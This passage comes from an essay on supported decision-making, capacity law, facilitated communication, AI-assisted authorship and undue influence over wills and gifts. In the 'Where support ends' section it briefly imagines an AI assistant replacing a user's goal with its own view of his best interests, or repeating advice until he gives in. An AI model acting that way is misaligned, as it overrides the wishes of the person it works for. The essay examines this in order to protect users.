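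Supporters also have duties. In Delaware they must act with ordinary care and must not make decisions for the principal or exert undue influence. Texas's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) adds a duty to act "loyally and without self-interest". In Ireland, anyone who uses fraud, coercion or undue influence to force a person into an assistance agreement can go to prison for up to five years.

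An Irish co-decision-maker must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm to someone is reasonably foreseeable. A co-decision-maker who believes the person can no longer decide even with their help, or has recovered enough to decide without it, must report this to the Director of the Decision Support Service, who supervises co-decision-making agreements.

A bank or clinic in Delaware must treat a supported decision as the principal's own, and the law protects it if it relies on the agreement in good faith. Clinicians may still refuse to act against their medical judgment. In Texas, anyone who receives a copy of the agreement must rely on it, but must also report any suspected abuse by the supporter. In New York, by contrast, Public.Law's *N.Y. Mental Hygiene Law Section 82.11* limits legal recognition to agreements that follow an approved facilitation or education process, and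 requires a facilitator's signature.

The institution also learns from a supported decision-making agreement that the person has a supporter, whereas the charity trustee's colleagues never learn about her assistant. Delaware makes this disclosure safer for principals, because a signed agreement cannot serve as evidence of incapacity.

The Committee says that access to support should not depend on a capacity assessment, so it would still object to Delaware's requirement that the principal understand the nature and effect of the agreement. Ireland requires a health professional to confirm that the person has the capacity to appoint a co-decision-maker. Rules like these can exclude the people who need the most support.

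### Could an AI assistant be a supporter?

In Texas and Ireland a supporter has to be an adult, which rules out software and the company that sells it. Delaware's definition of a person includes companies, so an AI company might try to sign an agreement as a supporter. But the state disqualifies most paid providers of support services, which include help with electronic communication and advice on banking or law. It makes an exception for paid "supported decision-making services", but it is unclear whether a chatbot subscription would qualify.

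People can still use an assistant informally. The Committee counts informal arrangements as support, and a human supporter could use an assistant to explain a lease. But an assistant used alone does not provide the legal recognition or the protection for third parties of a formal agreement. It also meets some of the requirements behind these laws better than others.

Many people choose their own AI assistant, but a relative may have installed it or an employer may have supplied it. An update can also change how it behaves without the person's choice. The Irish Act provides for agreements in which the person confirms that they have read about the appointment or that someone other than the proposed helper has explained it to them. An assistant's explanation of its own terms of use would not satisfy that rule.

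A supporter should be loyal and free of conflicts of interest. An AI assistant can't inherit the user's savings, as a nephew might, but its maker may earn commission on what the user buys. If the user's care home provides the assistant, the conflict is much the same as the one that disqualifies the home's owner from being a supporter in Ireland. Even if the company earns only a subscription fee, it has a reason to keep the user dependent, whereas the Committee wants support to build people's skills so that they can manage with less of it later if they wish.

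Deleting an AI assistant is far easier than removing a guardian, but it becomes harder once the assistant holds the user's passwords, pays their bills and reminds them to take medicine. Someone who can no longer write a letter alone may even need the assistant's help to cancel the service.

Human decision-making assistants in Ireland are accountable to the Director of the Decision Support Service, who can investigate them, and to the courts, which can remove them. These procedures do not apply to software. A person might be able to sue the company that provides the software, but that is slow and requires someone to notice the harm. However, a saved conversation can show an investigator exactly what advice the person got, whereas spoken advice usually leaves no record. The person would lose some privacy as a result.

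### SJ and her solicitors

The Court of Protection's late 2025 decision in *SJ v Cardiff & Vale University Health Board* shows how much good support from human helpers can achieve and where it stops. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A Welsh white leopard?* quotes the judgment at length. SJ has schizophrenia and diabetes that is very hard to control. She lived in a care placement and wanted to go home. The professionals who had assessed her agreed that she had litigation capacity but lacked capacity to make the decisions at issue, which concerned her care, residence and diabetes.

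Schizophrenia had given SJ avolition, a severe loss of drive. The experts thought proactive solicitors could make up for it, so their view of her capacity to litigate depended on the help her solicitors gave. Judge Muzaffer agreed that such help was relevant, given the duty to try all practicable steps to help someone before finding that they lack capacity.

The judge had difficulty with how the experts treated SJ's delusions. SJ believed that she had never needed to go to hospital for her diabetes and that she had "excellent and error free skills" in managing it. Her solicitors could prompt her for instructions, but even with more prompting she could not use her own medical history in giving them, and that history was central to the case. The judge also thought the experts had a "somewhat superficial understanding" of what conducting a case involves. SJ could describe the proceedings well,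 but neither expert had really explored how she would cope with the demands of the case.

The judge found that SJ lacked litigation capacity and capacity to make decisions about her diabetes and her care. SJ also lacked capacity to decide where to live, insofar as that depended on understanding the support she would get there. The judge then decided that staying at the placement with her existing care was in SJ's best interests. SJ's barrister had proposed a trial at home with four carer visits a day, but the judge accepted evidence that serious harm was close to certain. The court appointed her solicitor to represent her on the few remaining issues, including any application to appeal.

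SJ's barrister had also argued that she engaged with her diabetes care when carers prompted her, so their prompting should count as support. The judge held that the prompting kept her safe but did not lead her to make decisions with capacity. By the same reasoning, an assistant could remind someone to check their blood sugar every day without making them better able to decide how to manage their diabetes.

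Another party's barrister had cited the coherent way SJ pursued her case as evidence of her capacity. Her solicitors had helped make the case coherent, but they also raised the doubts about her capacity themselves, as their professional duties required. An AI assistant that drafts court papers has no professional duties of its own.

The Committee would object to how the case ended. SJ had consistently said she wanted to go home, and the court overrode her on best-interests grounds.

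### Where support ends

Owen, a hypothetical man with a brain injury that makes planning difficult, is using an AI assistant to choose between two flats. Four questions help show whether the decision is his.

Whether an assistant is supporting a person's decision or substituting its own depends partly on who set the goal. Suppose Owen is choosing between flats and wants to be able to walk to the canal where he fishes. The assistant supports him if it compares the flats on that basis. If it ranks them by rent because saving money seems sensible, it has replaced his goal with its own idea of his best interests.

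**Can he reject the advice?** Whether Owen has ever turned down a recommendation matters more than whether he has a "decline" button, which he may not feel able to use. If he has turned one down, it also matters whether the assistant carried out his choice or kept repeating the advice until he gave in. The Irish co-decision-maker's duty to go along with the person's wishes, unless serious harm is foreseeable, is a good standard here.

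**Does the result change when Owen's wishes change?** This check changes the wish and keeps the facts the same, whereas the assessor in Ruth's last interview changed the facts to see whether she could weigh them. If Owen gives up fishing and wants to live near his sister, the assistant should favour whichever flat is closer to her. If it recommends the same flat whatever he asks for, his wishes are probably not affecting the result. Someone could run this check on a copy of the assistant without troubling Owen.

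**Can he explain the decision later?** An explanation as simple as "It's near the canal" is enough. This is the least reliable of the four questions, because people with memory loss or speech difficulties may make a decision themselves and be unable to explain it afterwards, and because an assistant may have supplied the explanation. A poor answer is a reason to look harder at the goal, the advice and Owen's wishes, but it doesn't prove substitution.

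These questions do not settle whether Owen has mental capacity. SJ's solicitors would probably do well on them, since she had set the goal of going home and they put forward the case she wanted. They were supporting her, but she still lacked capacity. The man who invests on a chatbot's recommendations, by contrast, has full capacity, but if he accepts every recommendation without thinking, the software is making his decisions.

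### Is "masking" a fair word?

On the universal view, the trustee cannot lose her legal capacity, so her assistant has no legal incapacity to hide. The word "masking" also suggests that the real person is the one without help, and that institutions are entitled to see that person. People don't describe a busy executive's use of a good secretary this way. The Committee says that the need for support "shall not be used to question a person's legal capacity". An employer who searches a clear letter for signs of AI may be doing that.

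Many autistic people also use the word for the tiring work of hiding their autistic traits, often to avoid bad treatment. Applying it to a disabled person's assistant can make a reasonable defence against prejudice sound like deceit.

This objection is strongest when a decision mainly affects the person who makes it. Ruth will live with most of the consequences of selling her house. Her buyer needs to know that the sale will stand, but the law can provide some of that certainty without testing her mental capacity. Delaware, for example, protects people who rely on a support agreement in good faith.

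The argument from equal standing before the law is weaker when other people depend on the person's judgment. Families who use a charity's hall, for example, did not choose a trustee's AI assistant and cannot dismiss it, yet they may lose the hall because she voted for a sale she did not understand. Her equal standing does not answer their complaint that she was supposed to think about the sale and did not. "Masking" is a fair word for help that hides this from the board, whatever the reason she did not think about it.

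The board could respond without questioning her legal capacity by asking every trustee what the charity would gain and lose from the sale. It would first give each of them the papers in a form they can follow and enough time to read them. The Committee accepts that states may restrict legal capacity on grounds such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, provided they do so on the same basis for everyone. It also counts a rule as discriminatory if it has the effect of denying disabled people equal rights, even if its wording is neutral. A question put to all trustees will still be hardest for those with dementia, so the board would have to show that a trustee needs to be able to answer it to do the job.

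Compromise is harder with jury service. The Committee says that a person's decision-making ability cannot justify excluding them from a jury, and that they should have support if they want it. But a defendant facing prison could reasonably object if a juror couldn't follow the evidence and voted as an assistant suggested.

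## Testing whose words a message contains

To tell whether an assistant helped a person decide or decided for them, someone first has to find out what the person put into the message. Psychologists and speech therapists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, because people who cannot speak often depend on a device or a helper to produce their words. Their main test is simple, and an institution could adapt it to AI assistants.

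### How a communication aid writes a sentence

A communication aid shows or speaks text for someone who cannot rely on speech. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that people speak at over 150 words a minute, while text-based aids can be as slow as two words a minute. Older aids save effort by predicting the next letter or word, and an aid with a language model can suggest the whole sentence.

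The user types a few words or picks a cue. The software combines this with any other information it has, such as old messages, a profile of the user or a transcript of what the other person just said, into a prompt for the model. The model returns one or more sentences, which the user can select, edit or ignore.

At any of these points, the message can gain a meaning the user did not intend. For *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) interviewed people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. One man who could not find the word "sugar" said "coffee" instead, and his mother understood him. An aid that received only "coffee" might well offer "I'd like a coffee, please". The man could read only a few words, so he might not notice the mistake.

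A profile can supply even more. In *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a short description of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. Each time they typed "next", ChatGPT produced another friendly remark in her name. If a carer had written that description, the remarks would have expressed the carer's idea of her. In another demonstration, ChatGPT chatted about rain and a pub crawl using only the other person's side of the conversation, and the result could pass for ordinary small talk. Because the researchers staged both examples, the examples show what the software can do, not how disabled people use it.

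The user's final choice offers some protection, but a tired user may accept a sentence that is only roughly right. Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer predictions as they tire, since every correction takes more effort. They also point out that intent is hard to measure. In a laboratory, researchers can tell people what to say and count the errors, but in ordinary conversation only the user knows what they meant.

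### Three months with a personalised aid

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has typed instead of speaking for over a decade, tried to build an aid that sounded like him. He logged his side of face-to-face conversations for seven months, collecting almost 20,000 messages, and trained a language model on most of them. He then used the model every day for three months. As he typed, it suggested how the sentence might continue, and he could accept the whole suggestion or only its first few words.

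He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2%, and most often took a single word. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5. By these measures, nearly everything he said was in his own words.

His diary records smaller changes. Before the model existed, he was already avoiding swearing, gossip and dark jokes because he knew the app kept a record. He also removed some messages from the training data, so the model learned a better-behaved version of him. During the three months, he noticed suggestions pulling conversations towards familiar subjects and vocabulary. Once, when he was describing a study, the app added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not intended to say this, but it was accurate, so he kept it.

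That last example is hard to classify by asking who thought of the words first. The software supplied the words, but Weinberg knew whether they were true and chose to say them, as a minister does with a speechwriter's line. The arrangement depends on his ability to check the words. He reads well, has no cognitive impairment and designed the app himself. Someone who could no longer remember the study might have accepted the same words just as readily.

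### Facilitated communication

Griffiths and colleagues compare some uses of language models in communication aids to facilitated communication. Rosemary Crossley developed this method in Australia, and it spread widely from the early 1990s. A facilitator steadies a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard. Children who had hardly spoken began to produce full sentences, and many parents and teachers concluded that these children had always been intelligent.

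Most facilitators seem to have been sincere. The usual explanation is that they moved the other person's hand without realising it, as people do with a Ouija board. So neither a facilitator's honesty nor the quality of the sentences could show who was writing.

A message-passing test can show whose words a message contains. The tester gives the disabled person and the facilitator different information and sees whose appears in the answer. In a 1993 experiment by Wheeler and colleagues, a T-shaped screen let the tester show them different pictures. The pairs typed the right name only when both had seen the same picture.

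*Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports such tests with all 11 children who used the method at two schools in a Finnish city. The children had used it for one to three years, and staff considered six of them intellectually normal or better because of what they typed. When the facilitator knew the answer, the pairs of child and facilitator got 81 of 100 items right. When the facilitator did not, they got 3 of 190 right or partly right.

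The wrong answers also gave evidence about whose words were being typed. In one task the child saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit, while the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". No pair mentioned a rabbit, and one pair typed that a girl was sleeping in bed and that it was night. One boy could write his own name with a pen, but when his facilitator's eyes were closed, the pair typed five letters that were not in his name.

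Supporters of the method object that tests make people anxious, and that some disabled people cannot find a particular word on demand. Saloviita and colleagues tried to allow for both by using the school's own speech therapist as the tester, making the sessions resemble ordinary therapy, and accepting approximate answers. Anxiety also would not explain why the facilitator's words kept appearing. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* stresses the method's original aim of withdrawing physical support as the person learned to type alone. Anyone who reaches that worthwhile aim can show authorship by typing with nobody touching them, but the aim does not show who is writing while the support continues.

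The systematic reviews agree with the Finnish results. Ralf Schlosser and colleagues, in *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Four years later, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found no newer experiments on authorship. They counted at least 19 professional and advocacy organizations that warn against the method, which has led to false allegations of sexual abuse.

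### The messages in court

In an American case that involved a human helper and no AI, a jury convicted Marjorie Anna Stubblefield, a professor at Rutgers University, of sexually assaulting D.J., a man with cerebral palsy who could not speak and had legal guardians. She had facilitated his typing for two years. She said that they were in love, and the messages typed with her help said the same. Her defence was that he had the capacity to consent, and she wanted to use facilitated messages to help prove it.

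D.J.'s mother and brother had run a rough message-passing test of their own. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield* (2017), they asked questions that only D.J. could answer, and judged the typed answers to be wrong. (They must have known the answers themselves, so the point was presumably that Stubblefield did not.)

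The trial judge ruled that facilitated communication was too unreliable to count as scientific evidence, and Stubblefield did not contest this on appeal. The appeal court nevertheless reversed her conviction and ordered a new trial because the judge had also excluded other evidence, including Crossley's three-day assessment of D.J. for the defence. Crossley reported that D.J. answered 43 of 45 questions correctly with no physical support, but she held the answering device herself, and the prosecution argued that this was facilitation too. The appeal judges thought the jury should have weighed that dispute. A flawed set-up can make a test of authorship unreliable, so whoever runs one should record the set-up in enough detail for others to find the flaws.

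### Adapting the test to an AI assistant

Like the facilitators, an AI assistant can supply an answer that everyone credits to the person, though it does not move anyone's hand. It is easier to test than a human helper in one respect, because a tester can often check what information the software holds and clear it, but it is also much better at guessing.

Martin, a hypothetical man with aphasia, writes to his housing association by giving an AI assistant a few keywords. The association has received a long, forceful complaint about a leak and wants to know whether the complaint is really his. If he agrees to a test, it could have three steps.

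**The tester can ask for something the assistant was never told.** She starts a new conversation and switches off the assistant's memory, microphone, camera and access to email. Away from the device, she shows Martin one of ten photographs, then asks him to use the assistant to write about what he saw. A guess would be right one time in ten, so four correct guesses in a row would happen about once in 10,000 attempts. For a stricter test, she can put a description of a different photograph in the assistant's notes, as Wheeler and colleagues gave the facilitator a different picture. If the message describes the photograph in the notes, its content came from the assistant. She can then ask Martin about the leak itself, choosing a detail that a neighbour can confirm but the assistant's records don't contain.

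Martin may fail because he has forgotten the photograph or cannot find a keyword for it, so the tester should also let him point to it. In the Finnish study, eight of ten children pointed correctly, without help, to every picture the tester named. These children could recognise pictures and point to them, so something else contributed to their trouble with the typed answers.

**The tester can plant errors in some drafts.** She tells Martin beforehand that some will contain mistakes and that nobody will send any of the drafts. She gives him six short drafts and reads them aloud if he wishes. Three contain an error that matters, such as the wrong room or £50 of damage instead of £500. He has to object to those three and approve the others, because objecting to everything would not show that he can tell them apart. If he decided each one by tossing a coin, he would get all six right once in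 64 attempts on average.

This step tests whether Martin checks words that the assistant thought of first, as Weinberg did, which the photographs cannot test. Failing it is weaker evidence, because capable people skim too, and someone who types slowly may leave a small mistake to save effort. If Martin misses the £50, the tester should ask him directly how much the damage cost.

**Changing the wish.** Martin picks one of two cards, "repair my flat" or "move me to another flat", and hides it in an envelope. The tester opens the envelope only after he has written the letter with the assistant. They repeat this several times, and he has to choose each card at least once. As with Owen's choice of flat, the letter should match the wish on Martin's card. The most useful card is the one that conflicts with his profile, such as the move if the assistant's notes say he loves his garden. Hiding the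 card also stops the tester from steering him towards the answer she expects.

The three steps are a proposal, and nobody has measured how often they would misjudge someone. They would also take most of an afternoon, so a housing association that only wants to stop a leak should send a plumber without testing who wrote the letter.

### What a pass proves

If Martin passes, the content of those messages came from him or had his informed approval. The result applies only to that software and that day, because an update to the assistant or another stroke could change it.

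Passing the test does not prove that he has the capacity to make a particular decision. He could report accurately that he wants to move without being able to understand that he would lose a secure tenancy. SJ, whose solicitors argued her case for going home, would probably have passed a test of authorship, yet she lacked litigation capacity. The trial judge in Stubblefield's case similarly remarked that even if D.J. could communicate on some level, he was unlikely to have the intellectual capacity to consent.

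Failing the test does not prove incapacity either. The man who invests on a chatbot's advice has full capacity and might still miss every planted error. But if an institution has relied on the messages as evidence of capacity, it can no longer do so after a fail and should assess the person in some other way.

### Recognising a writer by style

Comparing a new letter with the person's old ones would be less intrusive. Computers can do this quite well, because people have stable habits of vocabulary, punctuation and sentence rhythm. But Malik and Awan showed in *The Assistant Erased You* (August 2026) how much of this evidence disappears when AI rewrites a text.

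Malik and Awan used blogs, work emails and news articles from before generative AI. A style-sensitive program learned each author's habits from known texts and then had to name the author of new ones. They then had a small language model rewrite the new texts to be clearer and more professional, and tested the program again.

| Type of writing | Authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting | Correct by chance |
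|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

Accuracy barely fell for the news articles because each journalist kept to a particular subject, which still identified the author. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google reduced accuracy on the blogs and emails about as much as the small model did. Most of the loss remained when the assistant was told to preserve the author's voice, while a simple grammar corrector lowered accuracy on the blogs by only 15 percentage points. In a group of 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough for the program to identify every author, but with rewritten posts it levelled off at about half as more posts were added.

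Malik and Awan tested software rather than human readers, and a daughter might still recognise her father's letter by a joke or an old grievance. Malik and Awan also cite earlier research in which detectors missed paraphrased AI text, so a heavily rewritten letter may be hard both to trace to its author and to identify as AI-assisted.

For a solicitor comparing a client's letters with older ones, a change of style is therefore poor evidence that someone else is now deciding, because a capable client who starts using an assistant will show the same change. Style is also weak evidence that a message is the person's own, because a person can influence the spelling or rhythm of a sentence without supplying its content. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues from style that people who type with physical facilitation add something of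 their own. Perhaps they do, but their contribution could be limited to style. Saloviita and colleagues similarly point out that the typing process itself could have produced the unusual spellings that earlier supporters cited.

### The users' reply

Many people who use communication aids are tired of having to prove that they wrote their own words. Gavin Clifton, an author who uses one, responds in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait*. Clifton's software turns a few keywords into relaxed, natural sentences. Without it, Clifton would often finish a sentence after the conversation had moved on, then delete it or fall back on a stock phrase. Clifton writes that this slow, clipped speaker "wasn't the authentic me", though other people might take it for the real person. Clifton welcomes questions about consent and whose words these are, but objects that the people who decide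 the answers have seldom been left behind by an ordinary conversation.

Suspicion also extends to messages written without AI. Weinberg used no AI suggestions in about 98% of his messages, yet a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Frisch and colleagues warn that visible AI features can make listeners wrongly believe that the software controls what the user says, and they want listeners to presume that the user is competent.

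Supporters of facilitated communication also ask others to presume competence, and that presumption led people to credit children with sentences the children had not written. Clifton and Weinberg differ in that they can write without suggestions, only more slowly, and an institution can check this. A fluent message from a disabled person is not a specific reason to doubt who wrote it. If an institution does have a specific reason, and the answer matters, it can begin by asking for a sentence or two written with the suggestions switched off, and give the person as long as they need. Many users could settle the question this way without facing planted errors or hidden cards.

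## Undue influence, wills and gifts

A woman can write a letter herself, understand it fully and still be doing what somebody else wants. When the reason is pressure or abuse of trust, English law calls it undue influence, and a court can undo a gift or contract or refuse to uphold a will. Judges developed the doctrine in cases about priests, fathers and husbands. It works well against a nephew who controls his uncle's AI assistant, but less well if the assistant influences its user without anyone directing it.

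### Miss Allcard's money

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is still the starting point. Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave its superior, Miss Skinner, almost everything she owned. The order's rules barred sisters from seeking outside advice without the superior's permission. Allcard later left and sued to recover what remained.

The Court of Appeal held that Allcard could have recovered what was left of her gift if she had not waited so long, although nobody had threatened her and Skinner had spent the rest on the order's charitable work. Lord Justice Lindley said that when a gift is too large to explain by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient has to justify it. Lord Justice Cotton said that in such cases the court acts on grounds of public policy, not because the recipient has done wrong.

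### Presumed influence and independent advice

The House of Lords restated the law on undue influence in eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues, 2001) treated influence as undue when the consent it produces cannot fairly count as an expression of free will.

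A claimant can prove actual undue influence, such as an unlawful threat. More often there is no evidence of open pressure, and she relies on presumed undue influence. She has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or was otherwise under their influence, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other person then has to explain it. For some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the court assumes the influence without proof. Marriage and the use of an AI assistant are not among them, so a user would have to prove that they relied on the assistant.

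Small gifts such as birthday presents need no explanation, but larger transactions need a stronger one the more they disadvantage the vulnerable person.

Independent advice can help show that a person made a gift freely, because a solicitor usually makes sure that a client understands what they are about to do. But Lord Nicholls pointed out in the leading opinion that a person can fully understand a large gift and still be acting under someone's influence, so the court has to decide whether the advice freed them from that influence. Advice from an AI assistant would be poor evidence that it did if the recipient of the gift had set up the assistant.

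The Law Lords also said that when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank should protect itself by getting confirmation from a solicitor who has met her in person, without him, and explained the risks in plain language. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025), the Supreme Court required similar care over joint loans that partly pay off one partner's own debts (reviewed in Hill, 2025, *Undue Influence*). The kind of loan triggers these checks, so they apply however well written a wife's emails are. This makes them harder to defeat by masking than a rule that applies only when someone notices signs of confusion. If her husband controls her AI assistant, though, she should leave her phone outside the meeting.

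### The American factors

American courts commonly look at the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's authority, the tactics and the fairness of the result. California's Welfare and Institutions Code makes these four factors part of its definition of undue influence, which is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court there considers:

- the victim's illness, isolation or dependence, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about it
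- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, lawyer or expert
- tactics such as haste, secrecy, affection, or control over the victim's information and contact with other people
- how unfair the result is, including how far it departs from what the victim had previously intended

An unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. The tactics used to exert such influence would be easy to carry out through another person's AI assistant. A carer who has the password to a man's assistant can filter his messages, choose which family news reaches him and have the assistant bring up his will late at night.

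Several states have responded to elder abuse by creating new presumptions of undue influence, allowing civil claims for it as a form of abuse, and increasing what a court can award when someone acted in bad faith. In recent California cases, heirs who used the newer rules recovered a larger share of the most they could have won than heirs who relied on the older law. Outcomes were not meaningfully linked to the parties' relationship to the deceased, although scholars had long suspected courts of using the doctrine to favour families. One drawback is that the same dispute can go ahead twice, as a probate petition and as an abuse claim.

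### Three grounds for attacking a will

In England, a will is harder to challenge for undue influence than a lifetime gift. The challenger to a will has to prove coercion. In *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, describes coercion as pressure that overpowers a person's mind without convincing them. Ashfords' *A first look at the recommendations in the Law Commission report 2025* notes that no presumption of undue influence applies to wills. For lifetime gifts, according to the law firm Sinclair Gibson, even honest advice can count as undue influence if it comes from someone with influence over the giver.

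Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) summarizes a case with a human helper. A mother relied heavily on her daughter, who held her power of attorney, and made a transfer that cancelled gifts of property her will made to her sons and others. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother or poisoned her mind against the sons. But the mother and daughter's relationship was one of trust, reliance and dependence, which was enough for the first part of the presumption of undue influence. If the mother had changed her will instead, the sons would have had to prove coercion.

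A will can also fail because the testator (the person making it) lacked testamentary capacity, or did not know and approve what it said.

| Ground | What the court asks | Who has to prove what | Effect of AI drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of testamentary capacity | Was the testator able to understand this will and make it? | If the will looks rational and the testator signed it properly, the challenger has to raise a real doubt | Can hide the confused letters that would raise the doubt |
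| Want of knowledge and approval | Did the testator understand and intend what the will says? | The person relying on the will, though the court often infers it | Can produce clauses that the testator signs without understanding |
| Undue influence | Did someone coerce the testator? | The challenger | Little, unless someone applies pressure through the assistant |

The test of testamentary capacity comes from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). According to *Testamentary capacity* (Atkinson, 2024), a testator must be able to understand what a will does, roughly what property they have, and who has a claim on it. No disorder of the mind may distort how they dispose of their property. John Banks believed that a dead man was pursuing him, but the court upheld his will because the delusion had not affected it.

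The test concerns what a person is able to understand, so forgetting a relative's name does not in itself prove incapacity. But a more complicated will requires the person to be able to understand more. An AI assistant can draft a will with four trusts as easily as one with none, so a person may have the capacity to make the simpler will they wanted but not the one the assistant drafts.

AI drafting bears most directly on knowledge and approval, because even a testator with full capacity may not understand a document that software wrote. Charles Russell Speechlys' *AI Wills and Knowledge and Approval* cites a survey in which 72% of British adults aged 30 to 34 said they would consider using AI to write or update a will. The law firm warns that people may trust a clause because it reads well. They may not know that "per stirpes" passes a dead beneficiary's share to that beneficiary's children,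 or that a small amendment can revive a gift to a divorced spouse. A court is also less likely to assume that the testator understood the will if no solicitor was involved.

Two of the firm's other arguments are weaker. It says that AI, unlike a solicitor, will not ask about missing facts, but current assistants can. It also says that AI wills rarely come with a reliable record of what the testator understood. A saved conversation may provide one, though it would prove very little if the testator only kept replying "yes, that's fine".

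### Leonard v Leonard

Jack Leonard had four children, and after their mother died he married Margaret, a widow with a family of her own. In 2007 he made a will that left the bulk of his estate in equal fifths to Margaret and his children. In October 2015, five days before he turned 84, he signed a new one at home. It put most of his English assets in trust for Margaret during her lifetime and then divided them into sevenths, three of which went to her family. He died in 2019, leaving about £5.4 million, and his children challenged the new will.

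In *In the Estate of Dr Jack Lawrence Leonard Deceased*, Mrs Justice Smith (2024) had to decide whether Dr Leonard had testamentary capacity and whether he knew and approved the will's contents. Undue influence was not an issue. The case involved human helpers, and there was no suggestion that anyone used AI.

The will's drafter, a chartered tax adviser, had met Leonard twice in 2014 and dealt with him only by email for nearly a year before he signed. In May 2015 he told her that he had "appointed" an American lawyer to prepare a will for his property there. The same day, the lawyer wrote to the drafter that Leonard had not formally hired her and that she could not work out what he wanted. The drafter seems never to have replied.

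In late June, Leonard typed new instructions on his laptop, leaving shares to Margaret's "three surviving children". Only two were alive, as one daughter had died ten years earlier. The drafter received a corrected version, which had passed through Margaret's computer. The judge inferred that Margaret had noticed the mistake and suggested the correction. The next day Leonard sent the American lawyer a version with a different mistake about Margaret's family.

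Three days later his doctor found him confused and sent him to hospital. In August a neuropsychologist described his cognitive impairment as mild to moderate, although he still scored from average to superior in general intellectual ability. Margaret began writing most of the emails to the drafter. On 2 October, after two years of drafts, Leonard pasted in a standard clause about his personal possessions and asked whether it was "enough". He also asked whether Margaret would be responsible for carrying out all his wishes. The judge concluded that he still wanted to leave everything to Margaret and did not understand the trust.

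Some of Leonard's other emails were very good. On 30 July he sent a friend travel directions that a medical expert called "meticulous". When the friend came to lunch two days later, he was not sure Leonard recognised him. Leonard also continued to pay bills and book travel. The judge said the decision had not been straightforward, but she gave these tasks little weight because they were far simpler than the will.

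She found that Leonard knew he was making a will and could understand what he owned and who had a claim on it, but could not understand what this will would do. The will left one of his sons, who lived in a house Leonard owned in Virginia, in an uncertain position. A clause about the house only worked if Leonard made an American will, and he never did. The judge held that, but for his dementia, he would not have left his son in that position. She also held that he had not known and approved the will's contents, since nobody had explained several of its important provisions. The 2007 will therefore stood. The drafter had said she was "totally satisfied" of his capacity, but the judge gave that opinion no weight.

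Margaret's small correction shows how help can hide a sign of confusion. It may have been entirely well meant, and it made the instructions more accurate. But the drafter never saw the original mistake, and the court saw it only because Leonard's laptop had kept the earlier draft.

### If an assistant had rewritten his emails

Suppose Leonard had used an AI assistant to rewrite all his emails, and that the assistant had information about his family and had processed the drafts of his will.

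| Evidence in the real case | What might have remained |
|---|---|
| Mistakes about Margaret's family | A correct list, with the mistakes surviving only in what he typed to the assistant |
| His question on 2 October | A clearer question, or no email at all if the assistant had answered him |
| His failure to comment on drafts or give instructions about the Virginia house | A prompt and sensible reply each time |
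| Medical records, scans and the August tests | All of it |
| Accounts from friends and relatives who met him | All of it |
| Clauses that nobody had explained | The same clauses, perhaps with an explanation from the assistant that he had not followed |

His children would have had a much harder case on capacity. The medical experts agreed that he had dementia and that people with dementia can have testamentary capacity, but they disagreed about how far his condition had affected it. Neither had examined him while he was alive. The expert who thought he probably had capacity relied partly on the opinion of the drafter, who had only emails to judge from for the last year. The judge thought that the documents Leonard wrote around July were enough on their own to support a finding that he had lost capacity. If he had sent fluent instructions instead, Margaret's family could have pointed to his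 test scores and to a division of the estate that the judge did not consider irrational.

The finding on knowledge and approval would probably have been more secure, because it depended heavily on what people had explained to Leonard. The assistant might also have helped him. He had repeatedly asked for a simple will, but the drafter kept sending complicated ones. If the assistant had noticed this and insisted on a page he could follow, he might have made a valid will. The judge accepted that he probably understood the broad plan, which was for Margaret to stay in the house until her death and for the estate then to be divided seven ways.

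Under *Parker v Felgate* (1883), a will can be valid even if the testator has lost capacity by the time of signing, provided that they had capacity when they gave the instructions, the will follows those instructions, and they understand that they are signing a will they asked for. The rule did not save Leonard's will, partly because the will did not match his instructions. If an AI assistant redrafts a will twenty times, it may be hard to tell which conversation contained the instructions, or how much of them came from the testator.

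The drafter could have avoided most of this by talking to him. Atkinson recommends meeting the testator in person, preferably when they sign or else shortly before, and arranging a capacity assessment if there is any doubt. A solicitor who asks "what happens to your son's house?" in person hears the answer before software can edit it. If a dispute arises later, the testator's own messages to the assistant may be the best evidence, so the family should save them before closing the account.

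### Who is behind the assistant?

Suppose Ruth, the widow in the earlier example, has £90,000 left after selling her house and buying the flat. She has the capacity to make gifts, and with her assistant's help she gives away £60,000. Whether she can get it back depends on who was influencing her.

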